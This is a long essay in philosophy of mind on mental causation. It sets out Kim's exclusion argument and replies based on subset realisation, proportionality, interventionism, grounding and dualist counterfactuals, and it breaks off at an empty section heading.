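Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson define realisation through causal powers. For Wilson, a power is a contribution that a feature makes to what a thing can do. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, and it falls when dropped because it has mass. On the "subset view", a physical property realises a mental property if all the mental property's powers are among the physical property's powers. *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* applies this view to having mass and having a mass of exactly 2.5 grams. Whatever an object can do because it has mass, it can also do because it has that exact mass, but the exact mass gives it further powers, such as balancing a 2.5-gram weight.

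The exact motions of the molecules in a hot gas can melt ice, and at a given moment they can also knock a particular speck of dust to the left. The gas's temperature has only the first of these powers, since another gas at the same temperature might knock the speck to the right. Similarly, a brain state might have the power to make someone guard a wound and the power to produce a particular trace on an electrode, while pain has only the first. The pain and the brain state do not contribute separately to the guarding. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, compares this with two people who pay a bridge toll once, using a five-dollar note from a shared piggy bank.

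Wilson uses powers to distinguish physicalism from views on which the mind adds something to physics. If a brain state merely realises a mental property, the property has fewer powers than the brain state. A strongly emergent property has at least one power that its physical base lacks.

The details of the subset view are harder to settle. On Shoemaker's first version, anything would realise an epiphenomenal pain, because the pain's set of powers would be empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set. Wilson rules this out by requiring at least one power. Paolini Paoletti (2024), in *Not So Weak Emergence*, asks why only some subsets of a brain state's powers correspond to a mental property. Melnyk had noted that the answer must depend only on physical facts, because otherwise those facts would not settle which mental properties a person has.

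Melnyk also objects, more importantly for experience, that having all the powers of pain guarantees being in pain only if pain is nothing more than a cluster of powers. If the hurting is something more, the brain could have all those powers without anything hurting. The subset view avoids this by identifying pain with its powers, but a dualist will not accept that identification.

### What determined behaviour implies for pain

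People use "physically determined" both for the claim that the brain fixes what someone does and for the claim that it fixes what they feel. Carroll's physics and the recordings from motor cortex bear on behaviour, while correlations between brain activity and reports of pain are evidence about feeling. Neither claim implies the other. A zombie's brain would fix all its behaviour without fixing any experience. If interactionism is true, a law of nature might let a brain state fix how much a burn hurts, but what the person says would still depend partly on the pain itself.

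Suppose a brain process precedes someone's saying "that hurts". The conclusions we can draw about the pain depend on how it is related to that process and on whether physical causes determine the words or only their probability.

| Relation between the process and the pain | Physical causes fix the words | Physical causes do not fix the words |
|---|---|---|
| The process is the pain, or realises it | The pain can help cause the words, because it belongs to what fixes them | The pain can help cause the words, together with something non-physical |
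| The pain accompanies the process by a law of nature | The process is enough for the words, so the pain seems to have nothing to do | The pain may supply what the process lacks |
| The pain varies independently of the process | The words would be the same with or without the pain | The pain may affect the words, but nobody could infer it from the process |

If physical causes determine what a person says about their pain, this casts doubt on the pain's causal role only if the pain is neither the brain process that produces the words nor something that process realises. The motions of the molecules in a sealed gas canister determine whether it bursts in a fire. The heat of the gas is still a cause of the bursting, because it consists in those motions, and the gas cannot be cooled while its molecules move as before. If the brain process realises the pain in this sense, explaining how the process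 produces the words also explains how the pain produces them.

This does not require the pain to be identical with the process. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy* that a property can be distinct from its physical realiser without being independent of it. They attribute to Fodor the view that mental causes work through the physical mechanisms that implement them. Kim tries to show with his exclusion argument that such a mental cause would still be redundant.

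If the pain only accompanies the process by a law of nature, a neuroscientist would observe the same correlations, but the case that the pain causes the words is much weaker. The pain is then like Lewis's "power on" light. In a world without that law, the pain would be missing but all the physical causes of the words would remain. A dualist could still appeal to overdetermination.

The brain might also realise one part of an experience and only determine another. It could realise everything that pain does, such as drawing attention to the burn and prompting complaints, while a law of nature merely linked the way pain feels to this activity. The pain would then make the person say "that hurts", but they would have said it even without the painful feeling.

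## Kim's exclusion argument

Non-reductive physicalists want to say that a brain state realises a pain, that the two are distinct, and that both help cause what a burnt person does. From the late 1980s onwards, Jaegwon Kim argued that no physicalist can say all of this. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, builds the argument on five premises:

1. Mental efficacy: mental events sometimes cause other events.
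2. Supervenience: whenever someone has a mental property, they also have a physical property, its "base", that guarantees it.
3. Closure: if a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time.
4. Exclusion: if an event has a sufficient cause at a certain time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination.
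5. Non-identity: mental properties are not identical with physical properties.

Kim's claim is that the five cannot all be true.

### The two stages

Suppose the pain of a burned hand makes someone want to run cold water over it. Call the pain M and the desire M*, and the brain states on which they supervene P and P*. The first stage of Kim's argument moves from the mind to the brain.

- Step 1. M causes M*. (Mental efficacy)
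- Step 2. M* has a physical base, P*. (Supervenience)
- Step 3. Therefore, M causes M* by causing P*.

Kim reaches step 3 by asking what is responsible for the desire. Once P* is present, the desire must be present too, whatever happened beforehand, so the pain seems to play no part in producing it. He thinks the pain can play a part only if it produced the desire by producing P*. Similarly, we can make a painting more beautiful only by changing it physically, and relieve a headache only by changing the brain.

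The argument doesn't need its first stage when the effect is someone saying "that hurts", because the movement of the tongue is already physical. It starts instead from the claim that the pain causes the movement. The second stage is about what else causes P*.

- Step 4. M has a physical base, P. (Supervenience)
- Step 5. P is a sufficient cause of P*. (Closure)
- Step 6. M is not identical with P. (Non-identity)
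- Step 7. M and P do not overdetermine P*.
- Step 8. Therefore, only one of them causes P*, and it is P. (Exclusion and closure)

Step 7 relies on the fact that the pain depends on P, whereas the bullet and the bolt of lightning that hit the man were independent of each other. Kim chooses P over the pain in step 8 because, if P were not a cause of P*, closure would require some other physical cause at the same moment, and we would then have to choose between the pain and that cause.

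Step 8 contradicts step 3, so at least one premise is false. If the false premise is non-identity, M is P and the two do not compete as causes. If the physicalist keeps non-identity, the pain does not cause the desire, although the desire reliably follows it. Kim compares the pain and the desire to two successive shadows of a moving car. The second shadow regularly follows the first, but the car produces both.

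### Gaps in the reasoning

Kim sometimes supports step 5 without appealing to closure. P guarantees M, and M is sufficient for P*, so P is sufficient for P*. Corry (2013) objects in *Emerging from the Causal Drain* that this works only if "cause" means no more than "guarantee, given the laws of nature". Many things can guarantee the same event in this sense, so they do not exclude each other. If causing means something stronger, such as actively producing an effect, it no longer follows that P causes P*.

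The appeal to closure avoids this problem, but Corry thinks it begs the question against emergentists, who believe that complex wholes have powers their parts do not account for. This is a fair complaint on the emergentists' behalf, but it does not help the physicalists Kim was mainly addressing, because they already accept closure.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The "Supervenience Argument"*, find a different gap. Step 6 is the claim that two properties are distinct, but the exclusion principle is about events. To connect them, Kim needs a further premise, that having one property is never the same event as having another. Without it, the steps show only that any pain with effects is identical with some physical event, which many non-reductive physicalists, including Fodor, already believed.

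This does show that the argument has a hidden premise, but even without that premise, non-reductive physicalists would still have to show that the painful event causes the words because it hurts. This is the same problem as in the soprano example. Kim hinted that he could restate the argument in those terms but, according to Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, he never did so explicitly.

### The premise Kim rejects

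Kim rejects non-identity. He thinks any physicalist must accept closure and supervenience. He is also unwilling to give up mental efficacy because, in his view, people act only if their decisions move their limbs, and they know things only if objects cause their perceptions and old beliefs cause new ones.

That leaves the exclusion principle, which Kim called "virtually an analytic truth", meaning true more or less by definition. This was too confident, since critics have proposed counterexamples. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2022), a memorial volume for Kim edited by Horgan and McLaughlin, Kevin Morris suggests defending the principle on grounds of simplicity instead. When two bullets kill one man, each bullet also has effects of its own, such as the noise of its firing. According to non-reductive physicalism, by contrast, every effect of a pain already has a sufficient physical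 cause. If Morris is right, non-reductive physicalism posits more causes than it needs but is not incoherent, which is a weaker charge than Kim's.

### Whether all causes drain away

The eight steps don't depend on M being mental. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, applies the same reasoning to lower levels. Pain supervenes on the brain's neurological properties, which supervene on its biochemistry, which supervenes on its atomic physics, which supervenes on the properties of its elementary particles. If every base excludes whatever supervenes on it, neurons, molecules and atoms cause nothing, and only the bottom level has causal power.

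There may be no bottom level. Block argues that physicists have not ruled out that matter divides endlessly, with new properties at every level. The Core Theory does not settle this, because something deeper may underlie the theory. If matter does divide endlessly, the exclusion argument seems to imply that nothing ever causes anything.

Block imagines a lawyer for a tobacco company who uses this in court. The lawyer argues that it is an open question in physics whether there is a bottom level, so it is also an open question whether cancer has ever killed anyone, and the company should not have to pay. Any sensible court would reject this defence, and Block concludes that the exclusion principle is at fault.

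Kim had answered an earlier form of the objection in his 1998 book *Mind in a Physical World* by arguing that supervenience relates properties of the same thing. A person's pain and its neural base both belong to the person, while the properties of a single neuron belong to the neuron. The exclusion argument is therefore about competition between two properties of a person, not between a whole and its parts.

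Block replies that this stops causal power from draining from people to particles, but that the drain that matters is between properties of the same person. A person also has biochemical properties and atomic properties, such as containing atoms in a certain arrangement, and causal power can still drain down through these. Kim conceded that exclusion within a level remained a problem.

Gozzano (2008), in *Levels, orders and the causal status of mental properties*, adds that the reply fits badly with Kim's own example of pain and C-fibres. Pain is a property of a person, but firing is a property of C-fibres. If supervenience never crosses levels, pain cannot supervene on their firing, which is absurd for a physicalist. If it can cross levels, the exclusion argument applies to every science above basic physics after all.

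Kim's better reply uses micro-based properties. A thing has such a property when it consists entirely of certain parts, with certain features, in certain relations. Being water is an example, if it is the same property as consisting of H₂O molecules. Water's causal powers don't drain down to H₂O, because water and H₂O are identical. If biological properties are identical with arrangements of molecules in the same way, they keep their causal powers too. This reply works even if matter has no bottom level, because the properties at each level are identical with arrangements of parts at the level below, so the two are not rival causes.

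The weak point is that one higher-level property often has several compositions. Diamond and glass are both rigid, although diamond is a crystal and glass is not, so rigidity cannot be identical with either arrangement of atoms. Kim usually responds to such cases by dividing the property into rigidity-in-diamond and rigidity-in-glass, with no single property that both materials share. Block objects that rigid bodies obey the same laws of motion whatever they are made of. These laws help explain why a bicycle turns when its rider leans, and dividing rigidity would make it hard to understand why rigid bodies made of different materials behave alike.

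So Kim can avoid the tobacco lawyer's conclusion, but only by extending reductionism to every science and giving up many apparently unified properties. Some philosophers would rather reject the exclusion principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reason that biological properties obviously have effects despite being distinct from their physical realisers, so mental properties can too. Others reply that this doesn't explain how either kind of property has effects. The comparison with biology also holds only if pain depends on neurons in the way that digestion depends on chemistry, which dualists deny.

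### Functional reduction

If pain has a different physical basis in humans and octopuses, it cannot be identical with any one brain property. Kim's two-step method of "functional reduction" is meant to identify pain with a brain property in one creature, or on one occasion, at a time.

1. Define the mental property by its causal role, as being in some state or other with certain typical causes and effects.
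2. Find the state that plays this role in the creatures under study.

Once scientists have done both, they can identify each instance of the mental property with an instance of the state they found, so the mental instance has all of that state's effects. They can do this for humans without knowing anything about octopuses.

Kim illustrates the method with a man called Jones:

- Jones's C-fibres are active.
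- In humans, tissue damage causes C-fibre activity, which causes winces and groans.
- By definition, to be in pain is to be in a state that tissue damage causes and that causes winces and groans.
- Therefore, Jones is in pain.

The third line is a definition, not a further law of nature. Kim's method therefore differs from an older model of reduction, due to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, which required only laws connecting mental properties with physical ones. Leibniz could have accepted such laws while denying that mind and body interact. If Kim's definition of pain were correct, it would explain without an extra law why pain accompanies C-fibre activity and not some other state.

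Melnyk, in a review also titled *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, points out that Kim's theory of events creates a problem for this kind of reduction. If pain is the property of having some state that plays a role, it is distinct from C-fibre activity, and on Kim's theory the two cannot share an instance. Kim could reply that there is no such general property, only a word that picks out different physical states in different creatures. Block reads him this way. On this reading, the pain of a particular burn has effects, but "pain" does not name a single kind of cause shared by people and octopuses.

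Kim thought functional reduction would succeed for beliefs and desires. The burnt person's belief that the stove is hot and their desire for cold water would then be brain states, and would have all the effects of those states. According to Melnyk, Kim's main reason was that it would be incoherent to deny that something had beliefs if it behaved and functioned exactly as people do. Melnyk finds this reason weak because philosophers have described apparent counterexamples that Kim does not discuss. One is Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table.

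### The residue

Kim did not think the method would work for how pain feels. His argument requires only that two people who function identically could have different experiences. It does not depend on the possibility of zombies, which he considered incoherent. One person might see red things the way another sees green things, although both call tomatoes red and stop at the same traffic lights. An itch might also play the causal role that pain normally plays. If such cases are possible, causal role does not determine how an experience feels, so no definition in terms of causal role can capture how it feels.

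Kim concluded that the intrinsic quality of a feel, such as the particular way a burn feels, is irreducible and has no effects. He thought the loss was limited, because the similarities and differences between feels can still be reduced. Two people whose colour experiences are inverted relative to each other are equally good at telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, and a causal role can define this ability to tell things apart. On his view, the burnt person can therefore distinguish a burn from a tickle and act on the difference.

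This compromise is uneasy. Two feels differ because of what each is like, so it is strange to say that the difference has effects but neither feel does. Kim can say that only the brain's ability to discriminate has effects, but then the felt difference has none. He still called the result "something near enough" to physicalism, because it left out so little of the mind.

### From "no definition" to "not physical"

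Melnyk reconstructs Kim's case against the physical nature of feels in four steps:

1. A mental property has effects only if it is functionally reducible.
2. It is functionally reducible only if people can define it by its causal role a priori, that is, by reflecting on what the word means.
3. Nobody can define feels in this way.
4. Therefore, feels are not functionally reducible and have no effects.

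Even if all of this is right, feels might still be physical through some weaker relation than functional reduction. Kim moves from "irreducible" to "outside the physical domain" without an explicit argument. Melnyk suggests that Kim assumed that anything physical must have a physical explanation if it has any explanation, and that only functional reduction could provide one for feels. A physicalist could reject either assumption.

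Melnyk mainly objects to step 2. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O by experiment, not by studying the word "water". Scientists might likewise discover that pain is a functional state, even though nothing in the meaning of "pain" reveals it. People's ability to imagine an itch playing the role of pain shows something about their concept of pain, but not necessarily about pain itself.

Melnyk draws a possible answer from Kim, though it goes somewhat beyond what Kim wrote. Physicalists usually defend such identities as the best explanation of why pain and certain brain states always occur together. Kim argues that identities explain nothing and are instead "rewrite rules" that let someone describe an already explained fact in different words. If he is right, inference to the best explanation cannot support them, and it is hard to see what other evidence could.

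Melnyk replies that an identity can improve a theory without explaining anything itself. A theory with one kind of state is simpler than a theory with two kinds and a law connecting them, and scientists count simplicity as evidence. This seems right, and it matters for the exclusion argument because Step 8 allows pain to have effects if M is P. Kim denies that the feel of pain is a brain state largely because he thinks nobody could have good reason to believe it.

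Simplicity would not be enough if inverted experiences were possible and not merely imaginable. If experiences were functional states, two people who functioned identically could not feel different things. Their experiences could still be brain states, however, as long as their brains differed physically.

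## Replies that keep mental causes

Kim argued that non-reductive physicalists must either identify pain with a brain state or deny that pain causes anything. Most reject both options and argue against his exclusion principle, which says that an event with a sufficient cause has no other cause. Their replies usually compare what a person did with what the person would have done without the mental state, or without the brain state that realises it.

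### A test for overdetermination

Karen Bennett proposed a test to separate genuine overdetermination, like that of the bullet and the lightning, from other cases with two causes. Two events overdetermine an effect only if each would still have led to it without the other. Kroedel uses the same test in *The Exclusion Problem* but notes that Bennett's version is stricter, because she requires the claim about each event to be true "non-vacuously". Philosophers often count any statement about what would follow from an impossible situation as vacuously true.

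Suppose that a burnt person's pain and the brain state that realises it both cause the words "that hurts". By Bennett's test, they overdetermine the words only if it is non-vacuously true that the brain state would have led to the same words without the pain. Non-reductive physicalists think that this brain state cannot occur without the pain, so for them the conditional is only vacuously true. The pain and the brain state can then both cause the words without overdetermining them, as a bullet and a lightning strike might overdetermine a death.

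This makes non-reductive physicalism consistent, but it does not explain what the pain contributes. Menzies (2015) defended the same view in *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, but still thought that such replies left an impression of redundancy.

Kroedel also describes two simultaneous causes that clearly do not overdetermine their effect. A jury of two must be unanimous to convict, and both jurors vote to convict. Each vote is a cause of the defendant's imprisonment, because without it the defendant would have gone free. But Kim's principle applies only when one cause is sufficient, and neither vote was sufficient without the other, so the example does not refute the principle. To refute it, critics need a case where one cause is sufficient and something else is also a cause.

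### The pigeon and the scarlet chip

Stephen Yablo offered such a case in 1992. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet chip. The chip's being scarlet is sufficient for the peck, so by the exclusion principle its being red does not cause anything. But its being red seems a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, since Sophie would have pecked just as readily at a crimson chip.

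Yablo concluded that a cause should be "proportional" to its effect, meaning it should include what the effect depended on and leave out details that made no difference. The proportional cause of Sophie's pecking is that the chip is red. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, describes another pigeon, Alice, who pecks only at scarlet things, so "red" is too general to be the proportional cause of her pecking.

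Pain may be related to a pattern of firing neurons as red is to scarlet. If a slightly different pattern would have realised the same pain and led to the same words, the pain is proportional to the words and the exact pattern is too specific. But the comparison is imperfect. *Mental Causation and Exclusion* (Bermúdez and Cahen, 2015) points out that scarlet is a particular way of being red, and a realiser may not be related in that way to what it realises. A dualist would certainly deny that a pattern of firing is a way of being in pain.

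Menzies uses an example from Wesley Salmon to show that a sufficient condition need not be a cause. A man takes contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. Given the laws of biology, taking the pills is sufficient for this result but makes no difference to it. Menzies argues that the causal argument for physicalism confuses being sufficient for an effect with making a difference to it. The evidence for closure shows that physical conditions are sufficient for what people do. When people say that pain makes them cry out, they mean that it makes a difference. A brain state can be sufficient for the cry while a distinct mental state makes the difference, so the physicalist's conclusion does not follow.

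Kim could reply that a real cause has to produce its effect through a continuous process, perhaps one that transfers energy. Menzies answers that the man's pills also set off a continuous process in his body but are still causally irrelevant. This example shows that production is not enough for causal relevance, but production could still be necessary. If causes must both produce their effects and make a difference to them, a pain distinct from its realiser would still need its own connection to the tongue.

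Proportionality also seems to rule out many ordinary causes. People say that Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but eating it would have killed him too, so the proportional cause is his consuming it. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, replies that people who cite the drinking assume the alternative was consuming no hemlock, and that drinking it is proportional compared with that alternative.

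Another example suggests that proportionality is a guide to explanation and not a condition on causes. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, imagines hanging a 32-pound picture on a hook that holds 20 pounds. The proportional cause of its fall is that it weighed more than 20 pounds. But someone can just as well give its exact weight and add the rule that anything over 20 pounds falls. The exact weight also has other uses, such as working out the postage. James Woodward agreed in a reply that the exact weight and the rule together capture the same dependence, although he still thought that explanations can leave out details on which the effect does not depend. If this is right, pain may explain the words better than a list of firing neurons does, but the neurons' firing may still be a cause.

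### Interventions on the mind

Woodward's own theory of causation, interventionism, is roughly that one thing causes another if changing the first would be a way of changing the second. A thermometer's reading rises with the temperature of a room, but forcing the reading up does not warm the room. The change has to be of a special kind, called an intervention. In the definition that Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, quotes from Woodward's 2003 book, an intervention on X with respect to Y must:

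- cause a change in X;
- override X's usual causes;
- affect Y only through X; and
- be independent of anything that causes Y by another route.

On an interventionist account of causation, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else that might affect Y stays fixed. A drug trial that assigns patients by coin toss comes close to such an intervention. The coin determines who gets the drug, whatever the patients' health or wishes, and it affects their recovery only through the drug.

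Baumgartner argues that on this definition a mental state with a distinct physical realiser has no effects on behaviour. Suppose a burnt person wants cold water and turns on the tap. To test whether the desire caused this, an experimenter has to change the desire while holding the other causes fixed, including the brain state that realises it. But the desire supervenes on the brain state, so any change to the desire also changes the brain state, which affects the tap by another route. No change therefore qualifies as an intervention on the desire, and the desire does not count as a cause.

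The argument does not rely on closure, and Weslake (2024) notes in *Exclusion Excluded* that it would apply to any two properties related by this kind of necessity. For example, the temperature of a gas would have none of the effects of its molecules' motion. Baumgartner does not accept that mental states have no effects. He thinks that either Woodward's definition or non-reductive physicalism has to change.

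Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, answered that arguments of this kind rest on mistaken assumptions about what to control for. Experimenters control for other causes because these can mislead them. For example, a drug may look effective when it isn't if healthier patients choose it more often. The physical state that realises a mental state is not a separate influence of this sort. Woodward therefore relaxed the definition of an intervention, so that an intervention on a mental state may also change the physical state that realises it.

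Weslake gets a similar result by allowing two variables in the same causal model only if each can be set independently of the other. If the brain state makes the desire unavoidable, no model can include both, so an experimenter who changes the desire does not have to hold the brain state fixed. Weslake adds that scientists already do not control for the realisers of the properties they study.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) argue in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* that Baumgartner's argument requires strict supervenience. If the same brain state sometimes occurred without the desire, an experimenter could in principle hold the brain state fixed while changing the desire. But physicalists can hardly accept this, because the brain state would then not guarantee the desire.

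Baumgartner's more damaging objection to relaxed definitions is that if every intervention on the desire also changes its realiser, no experiment can show that the desire has an effect of its own.

### A desire with three realisers

An invented example shows what interventions can and cannot establish. Suppose that any of three patterns of brain activity, N₁, N₂ and N₃, can realise a person's desire for cold water. The person turns on the tap with probability 0.95 under each pattern, and with probability 0.02 without the desire, since people sometimes turn on taps for other reasons. The person's current pattern is N₁.

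| Change | Probability before | Probability after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the desire | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Replace N₁ with N₂ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Switch off N₁, with a 90 per cent chance that N₂ or N₃ takes over | 0.95 | 0.857 | 0.093 |

The last result, 0.857, combines the two possibilities (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02). Among 1,000 people in this situation, about 950 would turn on the tap if nobody interfered, 857 if someone switched off N₁, and 20 if someone switched off the desire. The effect of switching off N₁ depends on what would replace it. If nothing would replace it, switching off N₁ has the same effect as switching off the desire.

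On Woodward's relaxed definition, the desire is a cause of turning on the tap. It is also the better cause to mention in an explanation, because the action depends on whether the person has the desire and not on which pattern realises it. But the figures do not prove that the desire does anything beyond what its realisers do. If we already know that the brain is in N₁, learning that the person wants cold water leaves the probability of the action at 0.95. It also stays at 0.95 if we know about the desire first and then learn which pattern realises it. We therefore cannot tell from the probabilities whether the desire, the pattern or both cause the action.

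Rival theories of mind predict the same figures. An identity theorist can say that the desire is a physical property that the three patterns share. An epiphenomenalist can say that each pattern produces a non-physical desire that has no effects. The example also assumes that the three patterns affect behaviour equally, and only research on real brains could show whether the patterns that realise a desire do so. If the probability under N₃ were 0.4, the likelihood of the behaviour would depend a good deal on which pattern was present.

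In *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo report three experiments in which people without philosophical training were willing to count both a property and its realisers as causes, and did not mind the overdetermination this implies. These intuitions do not help Kim, who claimed that his argument relied on an intuitive understanding of causation. The result does not show that both are causes, but it makes it harder for Kim to treat the exclusion principle as obvious.

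### When a desire excludes its own realiser

Christian List and Peter Menzies went further in 2009 and argued that the desire can be a cause when its realiser is not. On their account, one thing makes a difference to another if two conditions hold:

1. In all relevantly similar situations where the first is present, so is the second.
2. In the most similar situations where the first is absent, so is the second.

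These conditions do not mention probabilities, so suppose that the person always turns on the tap when they have the desire and never when they do not. The desire then meets both conditions. N₁ meets the first, but it fails the second if N₂ would have occurred in its absence, because the person would still have turned on the tap. In that case, the desire caused the action and N₁ did not. List and Menzies call this "downward exclusion", and it reverses Kim's result. Menzies compares it with flipping a light switch quickly, where the flip caused the light to turn on but its speed did not, because a slow flip would also have worked.

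Downward exclusion does not always occur. If the person would have had no desire for water without N₁, then N₁ also meets both conditions. Whether a mental state excludes its realiser therefore depends on what the brain would have done without that realiser, which philosophers cannot work out by reasoning alone.

Bermúdez and Cahen object that downward exclusion violates closure. The realiser is the most plausible physical cause of the movement, so if the realiser did not cause it, the movement may have no physical cause. They consider and reject three replies Menzies could make: accepting the violation, weakening closure so that it requires only a sufficient physical condition, or claiming that realisers usually do make a difference. Menzies himself answered that closure is true of sufficient conditions but false of causes that make a difference.

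Physicalists seem to give up little by accepting that answer. Evidence from physics and physiology supports the claim that physical conditions fix what happens or its probability, and downward exclusion is compatible with that claim. Menzies's account is harder to accept when applied to ordinary physiology. It implies that if a slightly different pattern of activity in the motor cortex would also have closed a man's hand, the actual pattern did not cause it to close. Very few detailed descriptions of a cause would pass this test.

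The three patterns might also share some general physical property that brains without the desire lack. That property would make a difference to the action, so even the stronger version of closure would not be violated. But it would then be hard to deny the identity theorist's claim that the desire is that property. To reach their stronger conclusion, non-reductive physicalists need the realisers to share no physical property relevant to the action.

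Woodward avoids this difficulty because he does not require causes to be proportional. On his view, the desire and the brain state can both be causes. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (2014), he defended a different treatment of exclusion from List and Menzies's.

Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Contrastive mental causation*, also keeps both causes, by holding that something is a cause only in contrast with a particular alternative. In the example of the tap, being in brain state N₁ rather than an inactive state caused the action, but being in N₁ rather than N₂ did not. Having the desire rather than no desire also caused it. This explains why "the brain state caused it" can sound right in one conversation and wrong in another. Kim could still ask whether the change from an inactive state to N₁ and the change from no desire to a desire are the same change. If they are, the contrasts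 give two descriptions of a single cause.

### Grounding and causes outside the head

In 2016 Thomas Kroedel and Moritz Schulz proposed a reply that connects causation with grounding and does not depend on comparing alternatives. On their principle, if a brain event grounds a pain and causes a person's words, the pain also causes those words, in virtue of the brain event's causing them. The two causes either do not overdetermine the words or do so harmlessly, because the pain's causal relation to the words depends on the brain event's.

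Michael Clark and Nathan Wildman replied in 2018 that the principle is poorly motivated and probably false. Some mental states depend on facts outside the head. A belief may be about water, for instance, partly because there is water in the believer's surroundings. The complete ground of the belief then includes things that play no part in moving the believer's arm to the tap, so it is unclear why the belief should share the brain state's effects.

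Weslake finds a similar problem for interventionism. Suppose the brain state is sufficient for reaching for the tap, but the belief depends on both the brain state and the surroundings. An experimenter could in principle hold the brain state fixed and change the belief by changing the surroundings. The arm would move as before, so the belief seems to have no effect on the movement. But in another causal model, which leaves out the brain state and holds the surroundings fixed, changing the belief does change the movement. On Woodward's theory, one such model is enough to make the belief a cause. Weslake thinks this exposes a weakness in the theory.

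A pain depends less obviously on its surroundings than a belief about water does. But on a functionalist view, a brain state realises pain only if it plays the right role, which may depend on how the rest of the nervous system is connected. If so, the state that moves the tongue would not be enough for pain by itself. Weslake cites Bennett's observation that functionalism in general conflicts with the assumption that the state that causes the behaviour also guarantees the mental state.

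### Whether physics can state closure

Yoshiyuki Ohmura and Yasuo Kuniyoshi, of the University of Tokyo, think that Kim's argument goes wrong earlier, when he equates causal closure with physical determinism. They make the case in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) and *Causal Stance* (2026). Like Tiehen, they point out that the equations of physics do not distinguish causes from effects. Newton's law f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without implying that any of them comes first. Engineers who change a force in order to change an acceleration can write

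a := f/m,

where the sign := means that the right-hand side sets the left. That sign belongs to the theory of causation and not to physics.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi call a description that uses only physical equations the "physical stance" and one that adds the direction of causation the "causal stance". They conclude that closure is meaningless in the physical stance because it is a claim about causes. It can be meaningful in the causal stance, but it may be false there, even if earlier physical states determine every later one.

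They are probably right that closure is not a law of physics. But interventionists can still state it and have reasons to believe it. Weslake states it using causal models that contain only physical variables. He says that every event has a sufficient physical cause in some such model, and that this cause remains sufficient whatever mental variables anyone adds. He thinks that the success of the sciences supports this claim.

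Ohmura and Kuniyoshi illustrate the failure of closure with a system that has two levels. The higher level selects a target, and the lower level changes so as to reduce the difference between its present state and the target, rather as a heating system warms a room to the temperature on the dial. In the physical stance they write the system's behaviour as

next x = f_c(x),

where x is the state of the lower level and c is the higher level's current selection. The lower level does not determine its own next state, because the rule also depends on c. They classify the higher level's selections as mental and conclude that closure fails in the causal stance.

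However, they also say that additional physical parts make the selection. If these parts count as physical, the next state still has a sufficient physical cause. Only the lower level fails to be causally closed, just as a radiator is not causally closed if a thermostat controls it. Neither Papineau's principle nor Weslake's implies that every part of a physical system is closed.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), which defends the same kind of model, says that researchers should use interventionism between levels only if they can intervene on the higher level without directly changing the lower one. This is essentially Baumgartner's requirement. The two-level model can meet it because the higher level has physical parts of its own. A desire that a brain state fully realises has no physical parts of its own, so the model does not solve the original problem.

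### Dualists and the same tests

Non-reductive physicalists want a reply that works for them but not for dualists, and Weslake believes interventionism provides one. If pain is non-physical, the pain and the brain state could in principle vary separately, so a causal model can contain both. Someone could then remove the pain and leave the brain unchanged. Given closure, the person would still say "that hurts", so the pain is not a cause.

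Kroedel disagrees, and describes a "super-nomological" dualism that gives special status to the laws linking brain states to experiences. On this view, when we ask what would have happened if someone had not been in pain, we should keep these laws in place, even if that means imagining a break in an ordinary law of physics. We should therefore imagine the person with a different brain state, rather than with the same brain state and no pain. The person would then not have said "that hurts", so the words depended on the pain. In a related chapter, *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, he argues that causal models can also represent mental causes, though the models must be somewhat unorthodox.

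Kroedel also thinks that this dualism can avoid overdetermination. Suppose that a headache and the firing of C-fibres both cause a hand to move towards an aspirin. They overdetermine the movement only if the hand would still have moved with the headache but without the C-fibres firing. For the headache to occur without that firing, someone might have had to implant different fibres in the brain, and these might not have been properly connected to the nerves that control the hand. The hand might then not have moved, so the headache and the C-fibres do not overdetermine its movement.

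Passing the test in this way gives little support to the claim that the headache causes the hand to move. Kroedel accepts that on his dualism the hand would still have moved if the C-fibres had fired without the headache, and that this other half of the test is not just vacuously true. A sceptic can also compare the pain with Lewis's "power on" light. If we held the connection between the current and the light fixed, we could say that the motor would not have run if the light had been off, but the light does not drive the motor. Kroedel's dualist needs a reason to treat the laws linking brain and experience differently from that connection.

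Another kind of dualist can also use Bennett's stricter test. *Metaphysical Necessity Dualism* (White 2018) defends the view that the laws linking brain states to mental events could not have been different. On this view, the brain state cannot occur without the pain, as physicalists also believe, but the pain is not physical. If the view is coherent, physicalists gain no advantage over dualists by claiming that the brain state and the pain cannot occur separately.

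The physicalist replies therefore depend on the assumption that the brain realises experience, and they give no argument for it. The assumption is fairly plausible for a desire, because what makes a state a desire for cold water seems to be largely what it leads people to do. In the tap example, the fall of 0.93 measures the effect of removing a state that plays this role, and it would be just as large if the state did not feel like anything. To isolate the effect of the feeling, an experimenter would have to remove the feeling without changing the brain's activity. This is impossible if the brain realises the feeling, and if a law of nature merely links the two, it would require changing that law.

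## Experience as an effect without effects

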